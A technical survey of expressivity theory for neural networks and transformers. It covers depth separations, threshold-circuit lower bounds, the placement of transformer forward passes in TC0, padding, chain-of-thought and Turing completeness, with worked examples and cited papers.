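This hardness depends on packing many binary digits into one real number. The k-fold tent map is above 1/2 at x exactly when the kth and (k+1)th binary digits of x differ, apart from boundary points. A network that receives those digits as separate inputs therefore needs only the three gates for XOR, for any k. Telgarsky's theorem does not give a corresponding separation for Boolean inputs.

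### A separation that uses many dimensions

Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir showed in 2016 that a network with one hidden layer can need exponentially more units than a network with two, even to reach a fixed accuracy. Their function has d real inputs, depends only on the distance from the origin, and switches value repeatedly across thin spherical shells. A network with two hidden layers can approximate it with polynomially many units. The first hidden layer approximates the squares xᵢ², which add up to the squared distance, and the second turns this sum into the output. With one hidden layer, the error stays above a fixed constant unless the number of units grows exponentially with d.

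The proof uses Fourier analysis. A unit in a single hidden layer varies in only one direction, so its Fourier transform lies along one line through the origin. The target function's Fourier transform spreads over all directions. In high dimensions, covering a useful share of it takes exponentially many lines, even if each line is thickened into a tube.

The separation holds for weights of any size and for most activations. But it requires the number of inputs, d, to grow, and the target function varies more rapidly as d increases. The error is the mean squared error under a probability distribution that Eldan and Shamir designed for the proof. The theorem therefore doesn't show that one hidden layer is inadequate for a typical dataset. It also doesn't separate two hidden layers from three.

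### Threshold circuits with unlimited weights

For Boolean inputs and unlimited weights, one of the main tools is the random restriction, which fixes most of the input bits at random. This tends to turn threshold gates into constants. Suppose a majority gate has 10,001 input bits, and coin flips fix all but ten of them. The number of 1s among the fixed bits typically differs from half by about 50, which is more than the ten free bits can make up. The output depends on the free bits only about 8% of the time.

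Kane and Williams, in *Super-Linear Gate and Super-Quadratic Wire Lower Bounds* (2015), used this method on Andreev's function, in which one part of the input selects a function and the other part supplies that function's input. A random restriction of a small depth-two circuit would leave only a few working gates in the first layer. There are too few such circuits to compute all the selectable functions, so the original circuit must fail for at least one of them. For depth three, they first used the discriminator lemma to remove the output gate, which is why that result requires a majority gate at the output.

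These bounds are modest. According to *Quantified Derandomization of Linear Threshold Circuits* (2017), depth-two circuits need about n^1.5 gates and n^2.5 wires, ignoring logarithmic factors, and the depth-three bounds are the same for a modified function. The logarithmic factors matter in practice. Krishnan and Mossel give the depth-two gate bound as a constant times n^1.5/log³ n. If the constant is 1 and the logarithm is base 2, the bound exceeds n only with more than about 600 million inputs.

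Progress since then has been slow. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* puts the best lower bound on size for depth two with unlimited weights at about n^2.5. For depth three, the best lower bound on the number of gates is still Kane and Williams's n^1.5, and nobody has proved a superpolynomial lower bound even for depth-three circuits with polynomial weights.

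Bounds for threshold gates can also fail for smoother units. Threshold circuits of any constant depth need more than linearly many wires to compute parity. But *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* shows that a depth-three sigmoid network can compute the parity of n bits with a number of wires proportional to n. One unit adds up all the bits and passes the total as a single real number, so each unit in the next layer needs only one incoming wire. With ReLU units, the same design computes the parity of 1,024 bits with 3,072 connections, compared with about 1.05 million in the counting network. The paper also extends the Kane–Williams depth-three bounds to sigmoid networks, but only if the weights are polynomial and the outputs for "yes" and "no" are clearly separated.

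### Why stronger proofs are hard to find

Krishnan and Mossel show that, for yes-or-no functions, proving limits on ReLU networks directly is no easier than proving them for threshold circuits, because ReLU networks can imitate threshold circuits at about twice the depth. A proof that an explicit function needs more than polynomial width at every constant depth would therefore prove that the function is outside TC0. Proving this for an explicit function is a famous open problem.

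Vardi and Shamir found a similar obstacle for approximation with real inputs in *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers* (2020). They proved that if a ReLU network of constant depth k and polynomial size approximates a polynomially bounded function, then so does a polynomial-size network of depth 3k + 3 with polynomially bounded weights. Small weights limit the effect of rounding, so threshold circuits can replace the real-valued computation. They conclude that separating constant depths beyond four would require solving open problems about those circuits. Telgarsky's theorem avoids this obstacle because the depth of his larger networks keeps growing.

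For threshold circuits with polynomial weights, the separation between depths two and three is a theorem, while nobody has separated depth three from any larger constant depth. From depth four onwards there is a further obstacle, the natural proofs barrier, which Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich discovered in the 1990s. Applied to TC0, the argument goes as follows:

1. Many lower-bound proofs identify a property that no function in the circuit class has, and then show that the target function has it.
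2. Razborov and Rudich call such a proof natural if the property is common among all functions and easy to test. "Easy" means that a program with the function's full table of 2^n outputs can run the test in time polynomial in the length of the table.
3. Cryptographers have designed families of pseudorandom functions, in which a secret key selects a function that has small circuits but looks random to any efficient program without the key. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold constructed such a family in TC0, assuming that certain problems in number theory are hard.
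4. A natural proof against TC0 would provide a way to detect these functions. The test would accept a noticeable share of truly random functions and reject every function in the family, because they all belong to TC0.
5. With a suitably long key, distinguishing the family from random functions should take much longer than testing the whole table. So if the cryptography is secure enough, the natural proof can't exist.

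The barrier excludes one style of proof, and only under a cryptographic assumption. It isn't evidence that the lower bounds are false. The classical proofs that parity lies outside AC0 are natural, and they succeed because AC0 is too weak to contain such secure pseudorandom functions.

Another result makes the remaining gap look small. Eric Allender and Michal Koucký proved in 2010 that if TC0 equals NC1, then for every ε > 0, constant-depth threshold circuits of size n^(1+ε) can evaluate Boolean formulas. Proving that this task needs size n^1.01 at every constant depth would therefore separate the two classes. Known wire bounds for parity also have exponents above 1, but these exponents approach 1 as depth increases.

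### Explicit functions outside TC0 in 2026

The permanent is one explicit example of a function that uniform TC0 circuits cannot compute. Another is deciding whether a fully quantified Boolean formula ("for every x there is a y such that…") is true. Uniform TC0 circuits can be evaluated using only logarithmic memory, and a standard theorem shows that this problem needs more.

Much less is known about non-uniform circuits. Nobody has proved that NP contains a function outside TC0, or even that NEXP does, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. *Oblivious Complexity Classes Revisited* (2025) describes Ryan Williams's proof that NEXP is not contained in ACC0 as the best explicit lower bound. ACC0 is AC0 with added gates that count modulo a fixed number, and it lies inside TC0. Some functions higher up, in the exponential hierarchy, do require exponentially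 large circuits of any kind, but those problems are far harder than anything people normally ask a neural network to do.

Several results from 2026 don't change this. *The Exact Complexity of Majority in Depth-Three Circuits with Bottom Fan-in Three* (2026) describes an OpenAI construction that broke a long-standing barrier for depth-three circuits, and extensions of it to every fixed depth. Those circuits use AND and OR gates but no threshold gates. *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* (Fakti.bg) reports a claimed lower bound of n(log n)^a gates, for some positive a, for detecting duplicates in a list with general Boolean circuits. The result awaits peer review. Even if it is correct, it doesn't place the problem outside TC0, because constant-depth circuits of polynomial size can compare every pair of items.

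According to Root.cz (*OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic also published proofs of the conjecture VP ≠ VNP in November 2026. The conjecture concerns circuits that add and multiply, and the permanent is its standard hard example. A proof would leave open whether Boolean threshold circuits of polynomial size can compute the permanent.

### What to expect behind a claim of impossibility

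Claims that no small feedforward network can perform a task usually rest on theorems about networks with one or two hidden layers, often with limited weights or specially chosen inputs. Claims about deeper networks with yes-or-no outputs usually depend on a conjecture such as TC0 ≠ NC1. Nobody has proved that NP contains a problem that polynomial-size networks with twenty layers and a yes-or-no output cannot solve.

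## How to place one transformer forward pass in a circuit class

A transformer is harder to place in TC0 than a feedforward network of threshold gates, because attention multiplies numbers that both depend on the input, exponentiates the products and divides by a sum. To prove that a forward pass stays in TC0, one builds a constant-depth circuit for each of these operations and connects the circuits layer by layer.

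### A circuit for each layer

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) gave the proof that most later work builds on. They assume that the whole vector at each position fits into c log₂ n bits, where n is the number of tokens and c is a constant. A vector with a fixed number of entries meets this condition if each entry has O(log n) bits, meaning at most a constant times log n. There are then at most 2^(c log₂ n) = n^c possible vectors, which is polynomial in n. So a depth-3 lookup table with about n^c gates, built like the one for feedforward networks, can compute any function of one such vector. The function can be an exponential, a division or an entire ReLU network, since the table only lists its values.

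A table can't add up contributions from all n positions, because together these have far more than O(log n) bits. Here the proof uses a separate adding circuit, whose depth D is also constant. This is the only part that needs threshold gates. One layer of the transformer becomes five stages:

1. For every pair of positions i and j, a table computes the attention weight exp(qᵢ·kⱼ), before normalization, from the two vectors.
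2. For every i, an adding circuit sums these weights over j.
3. For every pair, a table divides the weight by that sum and multiplies the result by the value vector vⱼ.
4. For every i, an adding circuit sums the results over j.
5. For every i, a table does the rest of the layer, including layer normalization and the feedforward network.

In each layer, the three tables and two additions have a total depth of 9 + 2D. Computing the initial vectors adds 3 to the depth of the whole circuit, so a transformer with 100 layers becomes a circuit of depth 903 + 200D for every n. The circuit's size is polynomial in n because each stage needs at most about n² copies of a polynomial-size circuit.

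The adding circuit first rewrites each floating-point number as an integer. An exponent with O(log n) bits shifts a number by at most polynomially many places, so these integers have polynomially many digits. Suppose there are 1,024 integers. Threshold gates count the 1s in each binary column, as in the counting network for parity. Each count is at most 1,024, so it has at most 11 binary digits. The lowest digits of all the counts form one integer, the next digits form another, and so on. This leaves 11 integers with the same total as the original 1,024. In general, about log₂ n integers remain, and constant-depth circuits can add that few without threshold gates. The circuit then rounds the exact total back to a floating-point number.

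For a real model, the tables would be far too large to build. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has 65,536 bits, so a table would need 2^65,536 rows. This doesn't affect the proof, which only requires that the exponent c not grow with n. The proof also depends on few details of the transformer, because a table can hold any function. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that every architecture as easy to run in parallel as the transformer has similar limits. They call this the parallelism tradeoff.

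### Arithmetic without tables

*Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) replaces the tables with circuits that do the arithmetic. These circuits have size polynomial in the number of bits, so each number can have polynomially many bits instead of O(log n). The main tool is a 2002 theorem by Hesse, Allender and Barrington that TC0 circuits can multiply n numbers together. A circuit can therefore evaluate a power series with little depth, by computing all the powers in parallel and then adding them in one step.

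For example, one way to divide by b is to rescale it to lie between 1/2 and 1 and use

1/b = 1 + (1 − b) + (1 − b)² + (1 − b)³ + …

To compute exp(x), Chiang writes x as k·ln 2 + r, where k is a whole number and r lies between 0 and ln 2. Then exp(x) is 2^k·exp(r), and multiplying by 2^k only shifts the binary digits. For exp(5), k = 7 and r ≈ 0.148. Four terms of the series for exp(r) give 1.15946, and multiplying by 2^7 gives 148.41, correct to two decimal places. Higher precision requires more terms, which make the circuit larger but no deeper.

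With these circuits, Chiang proved that softmax transformers stay inside TC0 even with polynomially many bits per number. The proof works without rounding for attention that averages over all positions tied for the highest score, if the weights are fractions and the model has no layer normalization. Adding n fractions can multiply the number of digits by n, so the number of digits may grow by a factor of about n^L over L layers, which is polynomial because L is fixed.

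Chiang showed that TC0 circuits can approximate the output of a softmax-attention transformer with exact real arithmetic to within 2^(−n^k) for any fixed k. Such a transformer could therefore compute something outside TC0 only if its outputs for "yes" and "no" were even closer together than that. Chiang acknowledges that nobody could compute at such precision in practice. The approximation result removes a possible objection to the earlier theorem, that the limit might come from imprecise arithmetic.

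The circuits are also uniform. An algorithm with logarithmic memory can generate each circuit in Merrill and Sabharwal's original family, and *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) strengthens this to DLOGTIME-uniformity. Since the permanent lies outside DLOGTIME-uniform TC0, no log-precision transformer with fixed weights can compute the permanent of matrices of every size in one forward pass. This result does not depend on any unproven conjecture.

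### How attention, precision and width change the class

If each position attends only to the single highest-scoring position, attention no longer involves a sum. With one attention head, each layer at most doubles the number of input tokens that a vector depends on. After L layers, a vector depends on at most 2^L tokens, and O(log n) bits are enough to identify them. Lookup tables can then do nearly all of the computation, and finding the highest score takes only comparisons, so the circuit needs no threshold gates. Hao, Angluin and Frank used an argument along these lines in 2022 to place such transformers in non-uniform AC0. Their result extends Hahn's 2020 proof that these transformers can't compute parity.

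If an attention head averages over tied positions, it computes a sum again. When every position has the same score, the head outputs the fraction of input bits that are 1. Comparing this fraction with one half computes majority, which is outside AC0.

With a constant number of bits, the circuit class depends on when the transformer rounds. In the 16-bit floating-point format, repeatedly adding 1 stops at 2,048, because the format can't represent 2,049 and rounds it down. A sum that rounds after every addition therefore can't distinguish 3,000 ones from 4,000. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) round this way in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, and their constant-precision transformers stay inside AC0.

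*Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (Chiang, Cholak and Pillay, 2023) instead assumes an exact sum that is rounded at the end. It shows that constant-precision transformers fall within a logic strictly weaker than uniform TC0. That logic can define parity but not, for example, the set of strings made of n zeros followed by n ones, so this bound alone doesn't rule out a transformer that computes parity. A claim about "constant-precision transformers" therefore needs to specify the rounding.

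| Attention | Bits per number | Width of the vectors | Uniformity | Class | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single highest score | Any | Fixed | None | Inside AC0 | Hao, Angluin and Frank |
| Average over ties | Exact fractions, no layer normalization | Fixed | DLOGTIME | Inside TC0 | Chiang |
| Softmax | O(log n) | Fixed | DLOGTIME | Inside TC0 | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| Softmax | Polynomial in n | Fixed | DLOGTIME | Inside TC0 | Chiang |
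| Softmax | Constant, rounding after each addition | Up to polynomial | None | Inside AC0 | Li and colleagues |
| Softmax | Constant, rounding after the whole sum | Fixed | DLOGTIME | Strictly inside TC0 | Chiang, Cholak and Pillay |
| Softmax | O(log n) | Polynomial | None | Exactly TC0 | Li and colleagues |

Only the last row is an exact match. It requires vectors whose size grows polynomially with the input length, and it allows an unrelated set of weights for each length.

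### Exact results with padding

An upper bound does not show how much of the class narrower transformers can compute. In each layer, attention compares about n² pairs of positions, while a TC0 circuit may have n³ or n^10 gates. Padding adds blank tokens to the input, which give the transformer extra positions at which to compute.

*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proved that polynomial padding is enough for transformers to compute everything in TC0. The proof relies on an older theorem that DLOGTIME-uniform TC0 contains exactly the properties of strings that first-order logic with majority quantifiers can express. Formulas in this logic can include phrases such as "there is a position i such that…" or "for most positions i…".

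For example, a string contains two adjacent 1s if there is an i and there is a j such that tokens i and j are both 1 and j = i + 1. To check this for a string of 100 tokens, the construction uses 10,000 padding tokens, one for each pair (i, j). At each padding token, the model retrieves the two input bits and checks the condition. To handle "there is a j", it averages the results over all padding tokens with the same i, and an average above 0 means that some j satisfies the condition. For "most j", it would compare the average with one half. Each further level of the formula takes another layer.

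With n input tokens, a formula with k variables needs about n^k padding tokens, so a formula with five variables needs about ten billion for a 100-token input. But the number of layers depends only on the formula, and one set of weights works for every input length. Together with the upper bound, this construction shows that transformers with averaging attention and polynomial padding compute exactly the functions in DLOGTIME-uniform TC0.

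Charles London and Varun Kanade of the University of Oxford proved similar results for softmax attention in a 2025 paper on pause tokens, another name for padding. With vectors of about log n entries, padded softmax transformers match log-space uniform AC0 at constant precision and log-space uniform TC0 at logarithmic precision. The weights may change with n as long as an algorithm using logarithmic memory can write them out. London and Kanade also showed that, without padding, constant-precision transformers cannot compute some functions in non-uniform AC0.

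Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) then varied the assumptions in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* to find out which ones matter. They require only that width times precision grow at least as fast as log n, because a vector needs about log₂ n bits to identify its position. Given this and a fixed number of layers, constant precision gives AC0, and precision that grows at least logarithmically gives TC0. Switching between softmax and averaging attention doesn't change these classes, nor does increasing the width up to polynomial. Extra width can't replace precision. Twenty one-bit entries can number a million positions as well as one twenty-bit entry, but a transformer with constant precision still can't count well enough to imitate threshold gates.

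Only the values that the model computes during the forward pass need the growing precision, so storing the weights with few bits doesn't by itself limit the model to AC0.

These equivalences hold for transformers that differ from ordinary language models. The softmax constructions sharpen attention as the input grows, and it is not known whether a softmax transformer with the same weights at every length can match them. Svete and colleagues conjecture that unpadded transformers with vectors of about log n bits can't compute everything in the corresponding class, unless a standard belief about circuit size is wrong. Prompts can partly compensate for these limits. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) construct a transformer with 2d layers that evaluates any threshold circuit of depth d if the prompt contains a description of the circuit.

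### Composing rearrangements of five objects

Composing a list of rearrangements of five objects is the standard example of a task that probably lies outside TC0. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that this task is complete for NC1 by showing how to turn any Boolean formula into such a list.

A list of rearrangements of five objects can compute AND. Let rearrangement A move the object in place 1 to place 2, the one in place 2 to place 3, and so on, with the object in place 5 moving to place 1. We write this as 1→2→3→4→5→1. Let B be 1→3→5→4→2→1. Performing A, then B, then the reverse of A, then the reverse of B gives 1→3→2→5→4→1. If we leave out A and its reverse, B and its reverse cancel, and every object returns to its place. The same happens if we leave out B and its reverse. So the list moves the objects only when both A and B are present.

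The result is again a cycle through all five places. Relabelling the places turns it into any other such cycle, so it can be an input to another AND. Negation takes one more rearrangement, which undoes the cycle if it happened and creates its reverse if it didn't. Each level of AND makes the list four times as long, so a balanced formula with 1,024 variables and ten levels becomes a list of about a million rearrangements. In general, formulas of logarithmic depth become lists of polynomial length.

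A transformer with a fixed number of layers and at most polynomially many bits per number can't compose sequences of every length of rearrangements of five objects in one forward pass, unless TC0 equals NC1. Conversely, if the uniform versions of the two classes are equal, some transformer with a fixed number of layers and polynomial padding can perform the task. Proving unconditionally that padded transformers can't perform it would therefore require proving that the uniform classes differ.

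The choice of five objects matters because the task is in TC0 with fewer. With two objects, the task is parity, since the result depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even. With three or four, constant-depth circuits can reduce the composition to a fixed number of counts modulo 2 and 3, which TC0 circuits can compute. Chiang notes that transformers with averaging attention and suitable position vectors can perform every task that is both within reach of a fixed-memory machine and in ACC0, the class with modular counting gates. These tasks include composing rearrangements of four objects.

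The result for five objects also extends to typical inputs. A shallow circuit can turn any list into a uniformly random one by inserting random rearrangements and their reverses between neighbouring items, and the original answer can be recovered from the new list's result. A circuit that did well on random lists could therefore be used on every list.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a result of this kind by Miles and Viola. The paper considers lists of rearrangements of five objects, drawn from the 60 that consist of an even number of swaps. It puts the best accuracy of constant-depth circuits on long random lists at one in sixty, the same as guessing. This bound too must depend on TC0 and NC1 being different, because otherwise a family of TC0 circuits would solve every list.

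### A lower bound that needs no conjecture

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved an unconditional limit for a different task. The model has to apply a series of functions given in the prompt, using each output as the next input. They showed that a decoder with L layers can't perform their L-step version of this task if

Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L)),

where H is the number of attention heads, d is the number of entries in a vector and p is the number of bits per entry.

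In a decoder, the type of transformer behind current chatbots, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, so early positions must process their part of the prompt without knowing what comes later. They can also pass on only a limited number of bits, and the proof relies on this bottleneck. In an encoder, every position can use information from every other, and Kolaitis and Sengupta note that lower bounds for encoders would imply lower bounds for constant-depth circuits that current methods can't prove.

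The theorem does not depend on the conjecture, but its conclusion is weaker. It shows that L layers with small vectors are too few for L steps, whereas the argument about rearrangements applies to any fixed number of layers and polynomial width. For any fixed number of steps, the task is in TC0, because a constant-depth circuit can do the lookups one after another.

The bound also applies only to extremely long prompts. A one-layer decoder with one head, 64 entries per vector and 16 bits per entry has Hdp = 1,024. The inequality then holds only when n is at least 2^160, or about 10^48 tokens. With two layers and the same vectors, n must be at least 2^2,560.

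### What a fixed model can do at a given length

These theorems describe what happens as the input length n grows, but people often misread them as statements about particular models. A deployed model has a fixed number of layers and a limited context window (Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256k tokens as an example). Merrill and Sabharwal stress that their negative results are asymptotic, and that transformers may easily solve the same problems when n is small. So the fact that composing rearrangements is complete for NC1 doesn't prove that a particular model can't compose 1,000 of them in one pass.

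Eighteen layers are enough to combine a list of 2^18 = 262,144 rearrangements of five objects. In the first layer, each position retrieves the rearrangement just before it and combines the two. In the second, it retrieves the result from two places back, which gives a combination of four. Each later layer doubles the span, so after 18 layers the last position holds the result for the entire list. There are 120 rearrangements of five objects, so the feedforward part of each layer needs a table of 120 × 120 = 14,400 pairs, with one ReLU unit for each pair. Attention must be sharp enough to pick out a single position, and positions near the start must treat missing items as "no change". Large language models have enough layers and units for this construction, although training may not produce these weights.

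This design needs one more layer each time the list doubles in length, so it doesn't contradict the theorem. If TC0 and NC1 differ, any given transformer must fail at some length, but the theorem doesn't give that length. He and colleagues trained small transformers on lists of 8 to 128 rearrangements without intermediate steps. Accuracy was high on short lists but collapsed as the lists grew, and models with more layers stayed accurate on longer lists.

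Failures on short inputs often have a cause other than circuit depth. In *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers*, Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar (2026) studied trees in which each node takes the majority of its three children. Computing the value at the root is in NC1, and nobody has proved that it lies outside TC0. They trained four-layer transformers on this task. With 27 input bits, accuracy was 79.7%, compared with 80.0% for a simple network that received only the fraction of 1s. When the training data also included the correct values for smaller subtrees, accuracy was nearly perfect with 27 and 81 input bits. Circuit depth can't explain the original failure, since a tree with 27 inputs has only three levels.

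Assuming O(log n) bits of precision is an idealization. Merrill and Sabharwal defend it by comparing the 16 or 32 bits of real hardware with GPT-3's context of 2,048 tokens, whose positions take 11 bits to number. Letting precision grow this way is sensible over a realistic range of context lengths. But if both precision and width stay fixed while n grows without limit, there are eventually too few distinct vectors to represent every position, and the exact results with padding no longer apply.

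A paper can also overstate what lies outside these classes. Addition is in AC0, and Merrill and Sabharwal's padding theorem implies that a single transformer with a fixed number of layers, logarithmic precision and enough padding can add numbers of any length. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless states that transformers with constant depth and finite precision can't compute multi-digit addition without intermediate steps. The failures on long sums that the paper cites therefore need a different explanation.

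## How written steps and repeated layers change what a transformer can compute

The TC0 limit applies to a single forward pass, but a language model that writes out intermediate steps runs a new pass for every token. Each pass can use what earlier passes wrote, so the number of layers no longer limits how many operations the model can perform in sequence.

Within one pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. For example, a position in layer 10 can use what earlier positions computed in layer 9. The longest chain of dependent operations therefore cannot exceed the number of layers, however long the text. When the model writes a token, a result from the top layer becomes an input to the bottom layer at the next position, so the chain can continue. A 32-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can perform a computation about 32,000 layers deep. Researchers call the text that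 a model writes and reads back before it answers a chain of thought.

### One result per token

For example, a model can compute the parity of 0111 by writing the running parity after each bit, which gives 0, 1, 0, 1. Each new token depends only on the previous token and one input bit, and the last token is the answer. Proofs that don't rely on any conjecture show that constant-precision transformers that round after every addition can't compute parity in one pass, but can if they write one token per input bit.

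The same method composes rearrangements of five objects. After t steps, the last written token represents the combined effect of the first t rearrangements. To write the next token, the model uses attention to fetch rearrangement t + 1 from the prompt, then combines it with that result using the feedforward table from the previous section's doubling method. A list of n rearrangements takes n written tokens and the same layers whatever its length, though attention has more positions to compare as the text grows. The doubling method works in a single pass but needs an extra layer each time the list doubles in length.

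In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li and colleagues trained small transformers on this task. In one setting, the models wrote the partial products before answering. In another, they were trained to predict the same partial products but could not read them back. Only the first setting worked well. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the rate expected from guessing a number from 1 to 5. Training on the partial products therefore can't explain the improvement on its own.

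### How attention finds the right position

At each step of the permutation task, attention has to pick out exactly one item in the list. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, do this with a code that they call the layer-norm hash. It represents a number x by the vector

φ(x) = (x, 1, −x, −1) / √(2x² + 2),

which has length 1. The product φ(q)·φ(k) equals 1 when q = k and is smaller otherwise, so hard attention with the query φ(q) selects item q. The code also ignores scale, in that x/i and 1/i produce the same vector as x and 1. This is useful because attention computes averages instead of totals, so a count often comes out divided by the position number i.

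The scores for neighbouring items are extremely close, however. The product φ(100)·φ(101) is only about five billionths less than 1. In the standard 32-bit format, the numbers just below 1 are about sixty billionths apart, so the scores for items 100 and 101 both round to 1 and attention can't separate them. Merrill and Sabharwal avoid this by letting precision grow logarithmically with the combined length of the input and the chain. They also assume hard attention. Softmax attention would have to multiply these scores by more than a billion to pick out item 100 reliably.

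Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, give a construction closer to real models, in which position numbers are in binary. To see why this helps, suppose each position has a code of 17 entries, each +1 or −1. A matching pair scores 17 and any other pair scores at most 15. If the model multiplies these scores by 10, softmax gives all the wrong positions in a 100,000-token text a combined weight of at most about 0.0002. However, the model's depth and width must grow with the logarithm of the running time it has to handle. The 16-bit format bfloat16 is precise enough, by the paper's bounds, for contexts of up to about 10^38 tokens.

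They also trained small transformers to imitate a search procedure for Sudoku. Models that kept the whole chain in context failed beyond a certain length. Larger models handled longer chains, while switching from 16-bit to 32-bit activations made almost no difference. These results fit better with a theory in which longer chains require larger models than with one in which they require higher precision.

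### From logarithmic to polynomial chains

Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens. A Turing machine is an idealized computer with a finite set of states and a head that reads and writes one cell of an unlimited tape at a time. The tape would not fit into a vector of fixed size, so each token records only a change: the new state, the symbol written and the head's movement. Suppose that the head starts at cell 0 and the first three tokens record these changes:

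1. Write 1 and move right.
2. Write 0 and move right.
3. Write 1 and move left.

To work out what the machine reads next, the transformer first uses attention to add up the moves. The total is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the machine is at cell 1. Attention then finds the latest step that began at cell 1, which is step 2, and retrieves the 0 written there. If the machine had never visited the cell, the transformer would retrieve the cell's original content. Finally, a feedforward network looks up the machine's next change.

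If a Turing machine can solve a problem in t steps, some transformer can solve it by writing t tokens. Conversely, an ordinary computer can simulate a transformer that reads n input tokens and writes t more in about (n + t)² operations, ignoring logarithmic factors, because each of the n + t passes compares one position with at most n + t others. The computer needs memory for only about t + log n symbols, since it can recompute everything except the written tokens.

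A chain of about log n tokens adds little to what a transformer can compute. Merrill and Sabharwal placed such models in L, the class of problems solvable with logarithmic memory, and Li and colleagues tightened this to TC0. The tighter bound holds because there are few enough possible chains for a circuit to check all of them in parallel. Ten tokens from a two-token vocabulary, for example, allow only 1,024 chains. For each chain, the circuit tests whether every token is the one the model would have written at that point. Exactly one chain passes, and the circuit outputs its answer. In general, log₂ n tokens from a vocabulary of size V allow n^(log₂ V) chains, which is polynomial in n because V is fixed.

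Transformers that write a number of tokens proportional to n can recognize every regular language, meaning any set of strings that a machine with fixed memory can recognize in one reading. The permutation task is an example. These transformers can also solve every problem that a Turing machine solves in linear time. They can't recognize every context-free language (the type that describes nested brackets and much of the syntax of programming languages) unless there is a general recognition algorithm that takes about n² steps. The fastest known algorithm takes about n^2.37 steps.

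Transformers that can write polynomially many intermediate tokens before answering can solve exactly the problems in P. These include solving systems of linear equations and deciding whether a directed graph has a path from one vertex to another. But these chains of tokens can be very long. For an input of n tokens, Merrill and Sabharwal's method for the graph problem uses on the order of n² intermediate tokens, or about 100 million when n is 10,000.

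A transformer that writes polynomially many steps can solve more problems than one limited to a single pass, even if TC0 equals P. A single pass of a fixed model without padding takes about n² operations, and by the time hierarchy theorem, some problems in P need more. However, the theorem only gives artificial examples of such problems. For the permutation task or linear equations, the claim that a log-precision transformer needs written steps still depends on a conjecture such as TC0 ≠ NC1.

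Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions use one set of weights for every input length. For these constructions, they assume averaging hard attention, a rule that stops each position from attending to itself, and normalization that can act on selected parts of a vector. Their upper bounds hold with or without these assumptions.

### Simulating a circuit gate by gate

Li and colleagues similarly prove that a transformer can simulate a circuit of T gates by writing T tokens. Each token is the value of one gate, and every gate comes after the gates that feed it. For the two-bit parity circuit (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y) and the input 11, the model writes 1 for OR, 1 for the inner AND, 0 for NOT and 0 for the final AND. At each step, the position vector specifies the type of the next gate and where to find its inputs. Attention fetches those inputs, and a feedforward network computes the gate's output.

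This construction needs only a constant number of bits per number and vectors with about log n entries. But the position vectors contain the circuit diagram, so each input length needs its own set. Chains of polynomial length therefore give the non-uniform class P/poly instead of P, and P/poly includes more than a single model could compute across all input lengths.

### What Turing completeness requires

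A kind of transformer is Turing-complete if, for every Turing machine, some transformer of that kind accepts exactly the same inputs. In a well-known 2021 proof, Jorge Pérez, Pablo Barceló and Javier Marinkovic showed that transformers with hard attention and unlimited precision are Turing-complete.

Such proofs need chains with no length limit fixed in advance. If a formula capped the number of tokens for each input length, anyone could run the model up to the cap to get the answer, so the model could solve only problems that some algorithm decides. But a Turing machine can accept some inputs and run forever on others, and a Turing-complete transformer must be able to do the same. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that this requires a different definition of acceptance, in which the model accepts an input if it ever writes a special token.

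No model with a limited context window meets this requirement. A model with a window of 256,000 tokens runs out of room after at most 256,000 steps. Brösamle and Eckstein analyse models that periodically write a summary, discard everything else and continue from the summary. Such a model needs a context proportional to the memory that the simulated machine uses, however long the machine runs. A computation with a million steps and 1,000 tape cells needs room for a few thousand tokens instead of millions.

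The early proofs all used hard attention. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) gave the first proof for softmax attention with one set of weights for all lengths. The proof avoids looking up tape positions by simulating a counter machine, which stores whole numbers, adds fixed amounts to them and tests whether they are zero. Marvin Minsky had shown that such machines can compute everything Turing machines can. A transformer can keep a counter by writing one kind of token for each increase and another for each decrease. The counter is zero when the two kinds are equally common, which softmax attention can detect by averaging. For general inputs, the model also needs information about relative positions. Without it, these models can't recognize palindromes, for example.

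The simulation is extremely slow. A tape holding 20 binary digits becomes a number up to 1,048,575, and a counter that changes by a fixed amount per token can take hundreds of thousands of tokens to double it. Brösamle and Eckstein give the number of tokens as exponential in the simulated machine's running time.

### Padding and repeated layers

Padding makes a transformer's computation wider but not deeper, because results from the top layer never return to the bottom. Padded transformers with a fixed number of layers therefore stay inside TC0. Li and colleagues offer a similar explanation for an experiment by Jason Wei and colleagues (2022), in which a model told to write only dots before answering did no better than one that answered directly.

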